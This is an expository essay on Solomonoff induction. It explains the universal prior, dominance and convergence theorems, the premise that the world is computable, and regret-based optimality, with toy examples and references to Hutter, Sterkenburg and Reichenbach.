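# The assumptions behind Solomonoff induction: computable laws, lasting regularities and the preference for simplicity

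## How Solomonoff induction works and where its assumptions enter

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical method for predicting how a sequence of observations will continue. The American researcher Ray Solomonoff published it in 1964. It takes every computer program that could have produced the observations so far and gives each one a weight that halves with every additional bit of length. It then predicts the next observation by adding up the weights of the programs that predict each possible outcome. No computer can finish this calculation, so the method serves as a definition of ideal prediction.

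Solomonoff induction addresses the problem of induction, which David Hume put into its classic form in the eighteenth century. People expect the next loaf of bread to nourish them because earlier loaves did, but the earlier loaves don't logically guarantee that it will. The problem is to explain what could justify the expectation.

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) argue in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that, with Solomonoff's method, the task of formalising optimal inductive inference can be regarded as done. Sterkenburg (2026) takes nearly the opposite view in *Solomonoff Induction*, arguing that there can be no universal prediction method and that every method anyone could actually run rests on assumptions that suit some circumstances and fail in others. The disagreement is about what the definitions of Solomonoff induction assume, so this section starts with those definitions.

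In *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction*, Yudkowsky (2021) uses chess to explain why people should study a method that nobody can run. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine with unlimited computing power could play perfectly by searching every line of play to its end. His account clarified the task, although it took another 47 years for a real machine to beat the world champion. A commenter, gjm, objected that Shannon's search is at least finite, whereas Solomonoff's requires infinite computation. This is a problem for the method as an engineering plan, but it matters less when studying what prediction presupposes, which requires only a definition of the method.

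### Bayes' rule and the need for a prior

Solomonoff's method is an application of Bayes' rule, the formula for revising one's belief in a hypothesis H after seeing data x:

P(H | x) = P(x | H) · P(H) / P(x)

P(H) is the prior, the degree of belief in H before seeing the data. P(x | H) is the probability of the data if H is true. The denominator P(x) is the sum of P(x | H′) · P(H′) over all the hypotheses under consideration, and dividing by it makes the revised beliefs sum to one. The rule follows from the axioms of probability, so there is little to dispute in it, but the choice of prior is open to dispute.

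Suppose we see the numbers 1, 3, 5, 7. The hypothesis "the odd numbers in order" fits them and predicts 9 next. *An Intuitive Explanation of Solomonoff Induction*, a 2012 tutorial whose first half Luke Muehlhauser wrote, gives another formula that fits, 2n − 1 + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4). The product is zero for the first four values of n and 24 for the fifth, so this formula predicts 33 next. Multiplying the product by a different constant can make the fifth number anything. Since each of these hypotheses gives the data probability 1, Bayes' rule multiplies all their priors by the same factor. The ratios between them don't change, so any preference for 9 must come from the priors.

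In practice a prior usually comes from earlier experience. Rathmanner and Hutter observe that this only moves the question back, because today's beliefs depend on yesterday's, and so on back to a first prior that had no earlier experience behind it. The Bayesian framework has no general rule for choosing that first prior or for deciding which hypotheses to consider. According to what Sterkenburg calls the Bayesian establishment view, no such rule exists, since the prior expresses a reasoner's inductive assumptions and nobody can justify those in an absolute sense. Solomonoff wanted to supply one prior good enough for every case.

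Once a prior is in place, prediction needs no further decision. A Bayesian does not have to pick out the true hypothesis. It is enough to average over all of them, giving each hypothesis ν its weight w(ν):

ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) · ν(x)

The probability that symbol b comes next is then ξ(xb) / ξ(x), where xb is the string x followed by b. Solomonoff's proposal is distinctive only in its choice of the hypotheses ν and the weights w.

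### From observations to programs

Solomonoff induction takes a finite string of 0s and 1s and assigns a probability to each possible next symbol. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that other inductive problems, such as forecasting tomorrow's weather or guessing whether the next raven will be black, take this form once someone encodes the observations as a string.

A hypothesis here is a rule that assigns a probability to every finite string. Such a rule μ is a measure if it gives the empty string probability 1 and if μ(x0) + μ(x1) = μ(x) for every x, so that the probability of x is split entirely between its two possible continuations. A measure is *computable* if a program can calculate its values to any desired precision. For example, the fair coin measure gives every string of n symbols the probability 2^(−n). A deterministic law is the special case that puts all the probability on a single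 infinite sequence, such as the binary digits of π. A computable law can also involve chance, as in an example that Gács and Vitányi (2011) give in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, where the even-numbered symbols of a sequence follow the digits of π and the odd-numbered ones are random.

Alan Turing supplied a definition of "program" in 1936. A Turing machine has a head that reads and rewrites symbols, one at a time, on an unlimited tape, following a finite table of rules. The Church-Turing thesis holds that whatever a person can compute by following a fixed procedure, some Turing machine can compute too. Mathematicians have tried many other definitions of a procedure, and none has proved more powerful.

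Some Turing machines, called *universal machines*, can imitate all the others. To imitate a particular machine, a universal machine needs a fixed string, called a compiler, in front of the input that the other machine would have received. In an example from *An Intuitive Explanation of Solomonoff Induction*, the compiler for a machine that squares numbers is 1011000. The number 42 is 101010 in binary, so the universal machine squares 42 when its input is 1011000101010. The input for squaring 43 differs only in the last bit. The compiler depends only on the machine being imitated, so its length is the same for every number.

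With a universal machine U as the fixed reference, the length of a program becomes a definite number. The *Kolmogorov complexity* K(x) of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U produce it:

K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

Rathmanner and Hutter compare two thousand-digit numbers. One consists entirely of 9s, and a short loop can print it. The other came from a random process, and almost certainly no program that prints it is much shorter than the number itself. The short phrase "a random thousand-digit number" doesn't specify it, because the phrase fits a huge number of others equally well. The definition extends from strings to hypotheses: K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that calculates the probabilities in ν. All these lengths depend on the choice of U.

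### The universal prior

The construction now needs a universal machine of a particular type, which computer scientists call monotone. It reads input bits one after another, writes output symbols one after another, and can never take back a symbol once it has written it. Let the input bits come from tosses of a fair coin. The *universal prior* M(x) is the probability that the output begins with x:

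M(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)), summed over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x

A program p is minimal for x if the machine has written all of x after reading p, but not after reading any shorter beginning of p. Without this restriction, the sum would count p again with junk bits added to the end. The term 2^(−length(p)) is the probability that the coin flips produce p.

The preference for short programs follows from this counting. Rathmanner and Hutter explain it by padding. Consider all strings of ℓ tosses, each with probability 2^(−ℓ). A program of k bits is the beginning of 2^(ℓ−k) of them, since the remaining tosses can fall in any way. Its share of the total is therefore 2^(−k), and a program one bit longer has half that share. The preference comes from the choice of a fair coin and a machine, without a separate rule favouring simplicity.

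Prediction follows the Bayesian pattern. The probability that b comes next after x is M(xb) / M(x).

In a 1960 report, Solomonoff first proposed a cruder rule, which gave a string the probability 2^(−n) if its shortest binary description has n digits. Gács and Vitányi list three problems with it. There are 2^n strings of n bits, so giving each the weight 2^(−n) makes the total one at every length and infinite over all lengths. Probabilities taken from a single shortest description are also always powers of two, which is absurd for a general theory of probability. And some principles of induction count against discarding every explanation except the shortest. M avoids all three problems by summing over all programs, yet on a logarithmic scale the sum stays near its largest term. Gács and Vitányi state that if the shortest program whose output begins with x has length k, then −log₂ M(x) lies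 between k − 2 log₂ k and k. For a program of 1,000 bits the gap is at most about 20 bits, which is small relative to 1,000 but allows M(x) to be about a million times larger than the shortest program's contribution.

### A machine with three programs

A toy machine illustrates the arithmetic. It is far from universal, since only three inputs make it print anything, and it prints only after reading one of them to the end.

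| Program | Length | Weight | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ones | 3 bits | 1/8 = 16/128 | 111111… |
| Alternate 1 and 0 | 5 bits | 1/32 = 4/128 | 101010… |
| Four ones, then zeros | 7 bits | 1/128 | 111100… |

The weights are a small example of the padding argument. Of the 128 possible strings of seven tosses, 16 begin with the program for all ones, 4 begin with the program for the alternating sequence, and one is the program for four ones and then zeros.

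Suppose the first observation is 1. All three programs predicted it, so their weights stay the same. For the second observation, two programs with a total weight of 17/128 predict 1, and the alternating program, with a weight of 4/128, predicts 0, so the method gives 1 a probability of 17/21. The second observation is 1, which eliminates the alternating program. The remaining two programs agree about the third and fourth symbols, so the method is certain of both, and both turn out to be 1.

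After 1111 the programs part ways. "All ones" still has its 1/8 and "four ones, then zeros" its 1/128. The next symbol is 1 with probability

(1/8) / (1/8 + 1/128) = 16/17

and 0 with probability 1/17. The four observations have done nothing to separate these two hypotheses, both of which fit perfectly. The odds of 16 to 1 come from a difference of four bits in program length. If a 0 now appears, "all ones" is finished, the 7-bit program is the only one left, and the method predicts zeros from then on with certainty.

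### Why the probabilities can sum to less than one

In the toy machine, M(1) is 21/128 and M(0) is zero. The remaining 107/128 is the probability that the coin tosses produce no output. The probabilities of the next bit can also sum to less than 1 later in a sequence. If the 7-bit program is replaced with one of equal length that prints four ones and then stops, the probability of a 1 after 1111 is still 16/17, but the probability of a 0 becomes zero, leaving 1/17 assigned to neither.

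Every universal machine has this property, because some of its programs print x and then compute forever without printing another symbol. So in general M(x0) + M(x1) ≤ M(x), whereas a proper measure would require equality. Such a function is called a semi-measure. These programs can't all be removed, because no procedure can identify them all. A program that has printed nothing for a billion steps may still print something at the next. However, a computer can run all programs in parallel and add 2^(−length) to a running total whenever one of them has printed x. The total rises toward M(x), but nobody can tell from it how far it still has to go. M is called *semi-computable* because it can be approximated in this way.

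Some writers interpret the missing probability as the chance that the sequence, or the universe, ends. Sterkenburg finds this at odds with the claim that any prediction problem can be encoded in a binary string, since the string could then also encode the end of the universe. He treats semi-measures mainly as a formal necessity, and there is a mathematical reason for this. An average over all computable measures is not itself computable, so it falls outside that class, but an average over all semi-computable semi-measures, with suitable weights, stays within its class. Only the wider class has a member that covers the whole class, and M is such a member.

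### Dominance

The sense of "covers" here is exact. For every hypothesis ν in the class there is a constant c greater than zero such that

M(x) ≥ c · ν(x) for every string x

with c about 2^(−K(ν)). This is *dominance*. Whatever probability a hypothesis gives to the data, M gives at least a fixed fraction of it, and the fraction does not shrink as the data grow. It depends only on how long a program the hypothesis needs.

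Gács and Vitányi give the core of the proof. Each hypothesis in the class describes the output of some monotone machine T that reads coin tosses. The universal machine U simulates T on the remaining tosses once it has read the right compiler r. Random tosses begin with r with probability 2^(−length(r)), so the probability that U's output begins with x is at least 2^(−length(r)) times the probability that T's does.

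A sum over deterministic programs can include the fair coin because the randomness can come from the input. Let r be an instruction to copy all later input bits to the output, and suppose it takes 10 bits. Any string x of n bits then has a program of 10 + n bits, r followed by x, so M(x) is at least 2^(−10) · 2^(−n). This bound is the fair coin's probability for x, 2^(−n), times the constant 2^(−10).

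A hypothesis that takes 100 bits to state has a c of about 2^(−100), which is less than one part in 10^30. But this factor applies only once, to the probability of the whole sequence. Spread over a million observations, it comes to a factor of about 0.99993 per symbol, and over a longer run the factor per symbol is even closer to 1. The toy machine gives an example small enough to check by hand. If the truth is "four ones, then zeros", the method gives the successive symbols probabilities of 21/128, 17/21, 1, 1, 1/17, and then 1 forever. The product of these probabilities falls to 1/128 and stays there.

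Rathmanner and Hutter also present the universal prior in the form of a Bayesian average, with weights that they write out explicitly:

ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(x), summed over all semi-computable semi-measures ν

This sum agrees with M up to a constant factor. It makes dominance easy to prove, because a sum of nonnegative terms is at least as large as any one of them. It also makes explicit the two choices a Bayesian has to make, the class of hypotheses and their weights. Solomonoff later proved that when the data come from a computable measure, the predictions of M converge to the true probabilities, and Gács and Vitányi point out that the proof relies only on dominance.

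### Where the method came from

Solomonoff studied physics at the University of Chicago, where he attended the courses of Rudolf Carnap, a philosopher who hoped to derive degrees of confirmation from logic. In the summer of 1956, Solomonoff was one of about ten participants in the Dartmouth conference that gave artificial intelligence its name. John McCarthy, one of the organisers, suggested that every mathematical problem amounts to finding an input from which a given machine computes a desired output. Solomonoff replied that predicting the rest of a sequence from its beginning did not seem to fit this description. McCarthy wondered whether a machine that printed the beginning and then carried on would supply a reasonable continuation, which is recognisably an early form of the idea behind M. According to Gács and Vitányi, the conversation got stuck at that point.

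Solomonoff then published a report in 1960 and a two-part paper in 1964, which contains several competing formulas and is not fully rigorous. Andrei Kolmogorov independently reached the same measure of complexity around 1963–64 while working on questions about randomness, and it is now named after him. Gregory Chaitin was a third inventor. Kolmogorov's student Leonid Levin supplied the precise framework in 1970 and 1971, including semi-measures and the dominance theorem. Solomonoff welcomed it, but it bothered him that M was not a proper measure, and he argued for years for rescaling it into one. In 2000 Marcus Hutter built the method into AIXI, an ideal agent that chooses its actions by the reward it expects under a universal prior over computable environments.

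### Where the premises enter

The toy machine had three hypotheses. A sequence that begins with 0 has probability zero on that machine, and no amount of data can change this, because Bayes' rule only redistributes belief among hypotheses already on the list. M's list is much longer and includes every computable measure, but it is still limited. Sterkenburg treats the restriction to computable sources as an inductive assumption like any other, and one that is hard to evaluate. Calling this assumption universal means holding that nature produces only sequences from such sources.

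In Solomonoff's method, observations bear on the future because each program determines both past and future symbols, and a program that has matched the data so far keeps its weight for the next step. It is easy to overlook that Bayes' rule alone does not provide this connection. If the prior consists only of a fair coin, all strings of a given length are equally probable, and the next symbol is 1 with probability 1/2 whether it follows four ones or a million. A reasoner with this prior obeys every axiom of probability but never learns anything. Solomonoff's method also includes programs that match the data so far and then break the pattern. They usually have less weight, and whether that amounts to assuming that regularities last is a question about the prior.

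The prediction also depends on the weights. If the two programs that remained after 1111 had equal weight, the probability of another 1 would be 1/2 instead of 16/17. Both weightings satisfy dominance, which requires only that every hypothesis have a weight above zero. The figure 16/17 depends on halving the weight with each extra bit of program length, and on the machine that determines those lengths. On a machine that needs seven bits for "all ones" and three for "four ones, then zeros", the same four observations would give odds of 16 to 1 in favour of 0.

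## The premise that the world follows computable laws

The best-known guarantee for Solomonoff induction applies when the data come from a computable measure. People often describe this condition as the assumption that the universe is computable, but that phrase can mean at least four things, and the guarantee requires only one of them.

### Four meanings of a computable world

The boldest reading of this premise is that the universe is a computer. In his 1969 book *Calculating Space*, the German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse proposed that all physical processes are computations, perhaps on a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that each update by a fixed rule depending on their neighbours. This went against the long-held view that some physical laws are continuous.

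The physical Church-Turing thesis, which is more modest than Zuse's, holds that a Turing machine can simulate every physical process to any desired precision. Someone can accept this thesis and reject Zuse's, because a machine can simulate a storm without the storm being a computer. The physical thesis also differs from the ordinary Church-Turing thesis, which concerns what a person can work out by following a fixed procedure. If a crystal flickered in a pattern that no program could generate, the physical thesis would be false, but the ordinary one would be unaffected because the crystal isn't a person following a procedure.

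The other two meanings concern only the data. The first is that the observed sequence is computable, meaning that some program would print it symbol by symbol forever. The second is that the sequence comes from a computable measure, which is a weaker claim because such a measure can involve chance.

Solomonoff's guarantee requires only that the data come from a computable measure. A universe with an uncomputable process in a distant galaxy would meet this requirement as long as the process never affected the observer's records. The physical Church-Turing thesis alone doesn't ensure that the requirement is met, because a world could evolve by rules that a Turing machine simulates perfectly but start from a state that encodes an uncomputable number. An observer who read off that number digit by digit could record a sequence that the guarantee doesn't cover.

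### The convergence theorem

The guarantee is a theorem that Solomonoff published in 1978. Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi (2007), in *Algorithmic probability*, state it for a sequence of bits produced by a computable measure μ. Before each bit, take the probability that M gives to a 0, subtract the true probability under μ, and square the difference. The expected values of these squares, added up over all time, satisfy

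Σ E[(M(0 | x₁…xₙ₋₁) − μ(0 | x₁…xₙ₋₁))²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) · K(μ)

where the sum runs over every n from 1 to infinity. Rathmanner and Hutter count the errors for both symbols, which doubles the sum and removes the 1/2, and they add a constant that doesn't depend on the data. An "error" here is a gap between two probabilities. If the source is a fair coin and M gives each side 1/2, the error is zero, even though nobody can guess the tosses.

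The proof starts from dominance, the property that M(x) is at least about 2^(−K(μ)) · μ(x) for every string x. Taking logarithms gives

ln [μ(x) / M(x)] ≤ K(μ) · ln 2

however long x is. The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its successive symbols, so the logarithm on the left is a sum with one term for each symbol. The next step is to average each term over the outcomes that μ makes possible. If μ gives the next symbol probability p of being 0 and M gives it probability q, the average is at least 2(p − q)². With p = 0.5 and q = 0.4, for example, the average is 0.0204 and 2(p − q)² is 0.0200. So twice the total of the expected squared errors is at most K(μ) · ln 2, and halving both sides gives the theorem.

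The probabilities that M assigns to the two symbols can sum to less than one, but the argument still holds because the shortfall only makes the logarithmic terms larger. Solomonoff (2003), in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, credits Péter Gács with the proof for M without rescaling. Solomonoff's own version rescales M into a proper measure, which he notes can make the bound much smaller.

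Suppose the shortest program for calculating μ has 1,000 bits. The squared errors then have an expected total of at most 1,000 × 0.693 / 2, or about 347. Each error above 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to the total, so the expected number of such errors is at most about 34,700. For errors above 0.01, the limit is about 3.5 million. These limits are large, but they cover an infinite sequence. The actual total is also unlikely to greatly exceed the limit on its expected value. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) gives a result of this kind for a closely related measure of error, whose expected total is at most K(μ) · ln 2, or 693 in this example. The probability that the actual total for that measure exceeds 713 is below 1 in 20,000.

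For a computable sequence the limits are tighter. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* derives a bound of K(μ) · ln 2 on the total probability that M does not give to the symbols that occur. Each wrong guess adds at least 1/2 to this total, because M gave the right symbol at most half the probability. If a 1,000-bit program generates the sequence, M therefore makes at most about 1,400 wrong guesses, which agrees with the 1.4 errors per bit of program given in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

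The program for μ has to cover everything the source will ever do. Solomonoff considers a system that has answered many algebra questions and suddenly gets questions about linguistics, where its errors are unlikely to stay small. A source that answers both has a much longer description than one that covers only algebra, so the bound on total error is larger and allows for the new mistakes.

### When the errors happen

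The theorem limits the total error but doesn't determine when the errors happen. Solomonoff infers that the individual errors must shrink faster than 1/n, where n is the number of symbols seen. Hutter and his co-authors say more cautiously that the expected squared error typically does so "if smooth enough". Without that condition, the rate can fail. For example, the squared error could be 1/k² at step 10^k for each positive whole number k, and zero at every other step. The squared errors would add up to only about 1.64, yet the error at step ten billion would still be 0.1.

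Hutter accordingly warns that, after a fixed number of observations, the total bounds give no guarantee about the next one. He also gives a bound on the errors still to come. Apart from a constant, after n observations their expected total is at most

[K(μ | data) + K(n)] · ln 2

where K(μ | data) is the length of the shortest program for μ when the program can consult the data so far. His example is a source that shows the same detailed picture over and over, with a picture that takes a million bits to describe. The original theorem allows on the order of a million errors. Once the first picture has appeared, though, the rest of the law is "show it again", and only a small number of errors remain. This comes closer to what people want from a theory of learning, but no program can calculate K(μ | data) in general, and μ is the unknown in the problem. An observer can't use the bound to find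 out whether the learning period is over.

### Coin tosses and quantum measurements

Chance is the easiest apparent counterexample to answer. Tossing a fair coin forever almost certainly produces an uncomputable sequence. There are only as many programs as whole numbers and far more infinite sequences of heads and tails, and the sequences that programs can print have a total probability of zero. But the fair coin measure is computable and very simple, so the theorem applies and M's predictions approach 1/2.

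Standard quantum physics gives only probabilities for the outcomes of many measurements. For example, a photon that meets a half-silvered mirror passes through with probability 1/2. If those outcomes are genuinely random, a record of them is almost certainly uncomputable, so not all observed sequences are computable. The premise behind Solomonoff's theorem still holds, because a short program can calculate the probabilities.

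### Sequences that encode the halting problem

A deterministic law can be a bigger problem for Solomonoff induction than chance, because it may not be computable. One example is the sequence whose nth symbol is 1 if the nth program in a numbered list of all programs eventually stops, and 0 if it runs forever. Every symbol has a definite value, but Turing proved in 1936 that no program can calculate them all. The measure that gives this sequence probability 1 is therefore not computable, so Solomonoff's convergence theorem doesn't cover it.

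M still predicts this sequence very well. The number of programs among the first million that eventually stop can be written in about 20 bits. Anyone who knew that number could run all million programs in parallel, wait until that many had stopped, and conclude that the others never will. So a program consisting of those 20 bits and some fixed instructions can print the first million symbols of the sequence. M therefore gives those symbols a probability of at least 2^(−20), reduced by a fixed factor for the instructions. Each wrong guess at least halves the probability, so M makes at most about 20 wrong guesses plus a constant. This limit grows by only one or two each time the length doubles. The result doesn't contradict Turing, since no program can calculate M either.

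The same information can come in a form that M can't use for prediction. The halting probability Ω, which Hutter and colleagues describe, is the chance that a universal machine eventually stops when its input comes from coin tosses. Its first n binary digits are enough to work out which programs of up to n bits stop, so no program much shorter than n bits can produce them. M never assigns those n digits a probability greater than a fixed multiple of 2^(−n), the probability that coin tosses would produce them. A world that displayed the digits of Ω one after another would follow an exact law, but Solomonoff induction would do no better than guessing in the long run.

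Solomonoff induction can still work when the source is uncomputable. Its success depends on whether short programs can produce the beginnings of the sequence, and the theorem doesn't establish this for sources outside its class.

### Laws stated over real numbers

Physicists usually write laws for continuous quantities such as position and field strength, whereas a Turing machine handles finite strings of symbols. In the comments on the online post *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, one reader wonders how many bits a Turing machine needs to predict Maxwell's equations, which involve continuous fields, and whether continuous mathematics is exactly computable at all. Another replies that some of it is and some isn't. Continuity alone doesn't rule out computability, because a computable measure only requires a program that can approximate its values to any requested precision,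 as a program can do for π.

But in 1981 the mathematicians Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed that the wave equation, the basic law for vibrations and light, can turn a computable starting state into an uncomputable one. A program can calculate the height of their initial wave at any point to any precision, but no program can do the same for the wave at a certain later time. The example depends on a starting wave that isn't smooth enough for the equation to apply in the ordinary sense. It also depends on measuring the distance between two waves by their greatest difference in height. If one uses the energy of their difference instead, computable states evolve into computable states.

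Nature may not contain such waves, and an observer might not be able to tell if it did. To extract an uncomputable sequence from one, an instrument would have to measure its height to ever more decimal places. Real instruments round their readings and add noise. If the noise follows a computable law, repeated readings of one height follow a law in which only the height can be uncomputable.

### A computable law with an uncomputable constant

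Mathematically, almost every real constant is uncomputable, for the same reason that almost every infinite sequence of coin tosses is. If a bent coin lands heads with probability r, and no program can compute r, then the probability measure over sequences of tosses is also uncomputable, even though the rule for combining the tosses is trivial.

Hutter shows that M still performs well. A statistician who doesn't know the coin's bias r can start with a uniform prior over all possible biases and update it after every toss. This procedure is computable even though r isn't, so M gives every string of tosses at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the statistician gives it, and predicts nearly as well. The limit on M's total error now grows with the logarithm of the number of tosses instead of staying constant, but the average error per toss still goes to zero. For a coin with a bias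 near 1/2, the growing part adds about 3.3 to the limit on the summed squared errors over the first million tosses and about 6.8 over the first trillion.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* states that M does not "merge strongly" with every such coin, meaning that its probabilities for events in the unlimited future need not approach the true ones. M does merge in a weaker sense, because its predictions for the next toss become accurate except at a share of steps that shrinks to zero. The thesis doesn't count the lack of strong merging as a failure of Solomonoff's prior, which seems right if the aim is to predict the next observation. The loss is more serious for someone who wants M to end up giving the true law a high probability, since that law is not itself one of the hypotheses.

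### Whether observations could settle the matter

No finite set of observations can refute the premise. Every finite string has a program that prints it, if only by containing a copy of it, and the fair coin gives every finite string a probability above zero. Finite data can't establish the premise either, because every finite string is the beginning of some uncomputable sequences.

The digits of Ω, for example, pass every statistical test for randomness that a program can carry out, so an observer would take them for coin tosses. If a world produced these digits, the premise that it follows computable laws would be false, but nobody could find that out by running tests on the record.

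Indirect evidence against the premise is still conceivable. Suppose an alien hands over a box and claims that it can tell whether any program stops. Running a program for long enough will confirm the box's answer if the answer is that the program stops, but if the answer is that it runs forever, running it can only prove the box wrong. A commenter on *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* points out that checking is already hard for some Turing machines with only six states, because whether they stop depends on unsolved mathematical problems. Still, if the box passed every test for centuries, and each computable theory of how it worked eventually failed, many people would begin to believe the alien.

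A Solomonoff reasoner couldn't join them, because the hypothesis that the box works for every program corresponds to no program and has a weight of zero. The post argues that a richer method would have the same problem. A method built on a stronger logic could include boxes that solve the halting problem. But Alfred Tarski proved that a sufficiently strong formal language can't define truth for its own sentences, so a box that judged all the sentences of that logic would also have a probability of zero. One commenter on the post proposes assuming that no relevant physics is uncomputable. Another suggests that if such a box existed, we should redefine "computable" to include whatever it could do. That would repair the method after the discovery, but it would mean that the original list of hypotheses was too short.

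### How strong an assumption it is

Hutter thinks the class of computable measures is broad enough for science. He finds it plausible that some computable process, possibly a probabilistic one, governs such things as the weather and the stock market. He considers it the largest class relevant from a computational standpoint, and adds that discovering an uncomputable physical system would overturn the Church-Turing thesis (strictly, its physical version). Statisticians often assume that observations are independent of one another, or that their probabilities don't change with time, but Solomonoff's theorem needs neither assumption. Hutter and Rathmanner describe the premise of a computable source as "a very weak assumption".

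Sterkenburg agrees that the class is very general but still considers it a restriction. He quotes the statistician Mark Schervish, who remarked that, as far as he knew, nature is not "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians are."

They agree on the mathematics but disagree about whether a very wide class of measures can stand in for all possibilities. How large the class is depends on how one counts, so its size doesn't settle the question. The computable measures are a negligible minority of all probability measures, just as the whole numbers are of the reals. Yet for any measure and any finite number of observations, some computable measure comes arbitrarily close to its probabilities. The program for that approximation may have to grow as the observations accumulate, and for Ω it grows as fast as the data.

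The record of science favours Hutter's view, but a selection effect weakens the evidence. Working theories in physics yield predictions that people can calculate, but scientists could hardly have tested and adopted a theory whose predictions nobody could calculate. The success of these theories is still good evidence that much of nature is computable to the precision that instruments reach. It is much weaker evidence about the rest, and the theorem as stated requires a computable source for the whole infinite sequence.

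## Dropping the assumption about the world: doing as well as any computable predictor

Solomonoff's convergence theorem requires a computable source, and no finite record can show that the world is one. The main reply is that Solomonoff induction does not need this assumption. The world may produce any sequence, but anyone predicting it must use some method. If that method is a fixed procedure, the ordinary Church-Turing thesis implies that a Turing machine can carry it out. It would then be enough for Solomonoff induction to predict about as well as every computable method, whatever the sequence.

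The reply gives up a guarantee of *reliability* for one of *optimality*. A reliable method converges to the true probabilities whenever the data come from a source in a stated class. An optimal method predicts nearly as well as every rival in a stated class, whatever the data. It can still predict badly if all its rivals do too.

Dropping the assumption hardly changes the mathematics. A predictor is a rule that takes the symbols so far and gives a probability to each possible next symbol. Multiplying its probabilities for each symbol of a string gives a probability for the whole string, so every predictor defines a measure. The computable measures that served as hypotheses about the source can therefore serve as rival predictors instead. Sterkenburg, in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (2018), considers this reading closer to Solomonoff's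 aim in 1964 of finding a method "at least as good as any other that may be proposed".

### Log loss and regret

Comparing predictors requires a score. With *log loss*, a predictor that gave probability p to the symbol that occurred loses −log₂ p bits. The loss is 0 bits for a probability of 1, 1 bit for 1/2, about 6.6 bits for 1/100, and infinite for 0. The probabilities of successive symbols multiply, so their losses add, and a predictor with measure μ has a total loss of −log₂ μ(x) on the string x.

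Now take a mixture ξ that gives each predictor i in some pool a weight w(i) above zero. The *regret* of the mixture against predictor i is the mixture's total loss minus the total loss of i. It has a simple limit:

ξ(x) = Σ w(j) · μⱼ(x) ≥ w(i) · μᵢ(x)

regret = −log₂ ξ(x) − (−log₂ μᵢ(x)) = −log₂ [ξ(x) / μᵢ(x)]

regret ≤ −log₂ w(i)

The inequality at the top holds because no term of the sum is negative. Dividing both sides by μᵢ(x) shows that the ratio in the logarithm is at least w(i), and taking logarithms gives the result, which is the dominance property in logarithmic form. The proof does not involve a source or an average over possible outcomes, so the bound applies to every individual sequence, including uncomputable ones.

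If a predictor has a weight of 2^(−100), the mixture's total loss can exceed that predictor's by at most 100 bits, however long the sequence is. Over 10,000 symbols, this is at most 0.01 bit per symbol. For the universal prior M, this excess loss, or regret, against any computable predictor is at most K bits plus a constant, where K is the predictor's Kolmogorov complexity.

The mixture achieves this because Bayes' rule moves weight toward the predictors that have done better. Take two weather forecasters with equal starting weights, one of whom always gives rain a 90% chance and the other 50%. The mixture starts by giving rain a 70% chance. After one rainy day it gives about 76%, because the bolder forecaster now has 64% of the weight. If it rains ten days in a row, the bolder forecaster loses 1.52 bits, the cautious one 10 bits and the mixture 2.52 bits. The mixture's regret against the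 bolder forecaster is just under −log₂(1/2) = 1 bit, where 1/2 is that forecaster's starting weight.

The toy machine with three programs reaches the limit exactly. On four ones followed by zeros, the mixture loses 7 bits in total, while the 7-bit program for that sequence loses nothing.

### What the regret bound leaves open

If every computable predictor fails on a sequence, M can fail too without violating the regret bound. On the digits of the halting probability Ω, for example, neither M nor any computable predictor can beat coin tossing in the long run. Defenders of M can accept this, since no computable rival would have done better.

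A Solomonoff reasoner can use a source of information that none of the hypotheses in M describe, such as the alien box that correctly indicates whether any program stops. A person who trusts the box reads its answer and expects later observations to agree with it. That procedure is computable when the box's answers are part of the data, so M's total loss stays within a constant of the loss of someone who trusted the box from the beginning.

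The bound is useful only when the constant is small relative to the length of the data, so the competing predictor must have a short enough description on the chosen machine. Against a predictor that takes a million bits to describe, the bound allows an excess loss of about a million bits. This is no guarantee over 10,000 symbols, because assigning probability 1/2 to each symbol would lose only 10,000 bits. The bound also doesn't guarantee that M will do nearly as well as whichever predictor turns out best in hindsight. For any finite string, some program prints exactly that string, and the corresponding predictor has no loss, but describing it can take about as many bits as the string itself.

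Low total regret also doesn't ensure good predictions at particular steps. M can fail to converge to the correct symbols even at steps where a computable predictor does. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, give an example in which every second symbol of a sequence repeats the one before it, yet M, without Solomonoff's rescaling, infinitely often gives the repeat a probability below some fixed number less than 1. A predictor that gives each option probability 1/2 for the first symbol of a pair and then copies that symbol predicts every repeat correctly. M's regret against this predictor is still bounded, so M must offset its losses on the repeats by predicting the first symbols better than the copying predictor does. The example doesn't contradict the convergence theorem because the sequence is uncomputable.

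### Reichenbach's vindication of induction

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed a defence of induction in the 1930s that also relies on comparing methods. He accepted Hume's conclusion that nobody can show induction to be reliable, but argued that it is still the best bet. Bakshi (2025), in *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction*, sets out the argument. If the world is uniform, induction succeeds, and other methods may or may not. If it is not uniform, every method fails, including induction. In either case, people lose nothing by using induction.

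The claim about non-uniform worlds is false, because a clairvoyant in such a world could predict it perfectly while induction failed. Wesley Salmon made this objection in a 1974 paper, long after Reichenbach had considered the case. Reichenbach thought an inductive reasoner would notice the clairvoyant's record and start to follow her predictions. Bakshi objects that Reichenbach gave no argument that anyone could carry out this strategy.

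Reichenbach's vindication also does not single out his own method, the "straight rule", which takes the frequency observed so far as the estimate of the long-run frequency. If the observed frequency approaches a limit, the estimates approach the same limit. But this is also true of a rule that estimates 0.9 for the first million observations and uses the observed frequency afterwards. The two rules can give opposite predictions for longer than a human lifetime.

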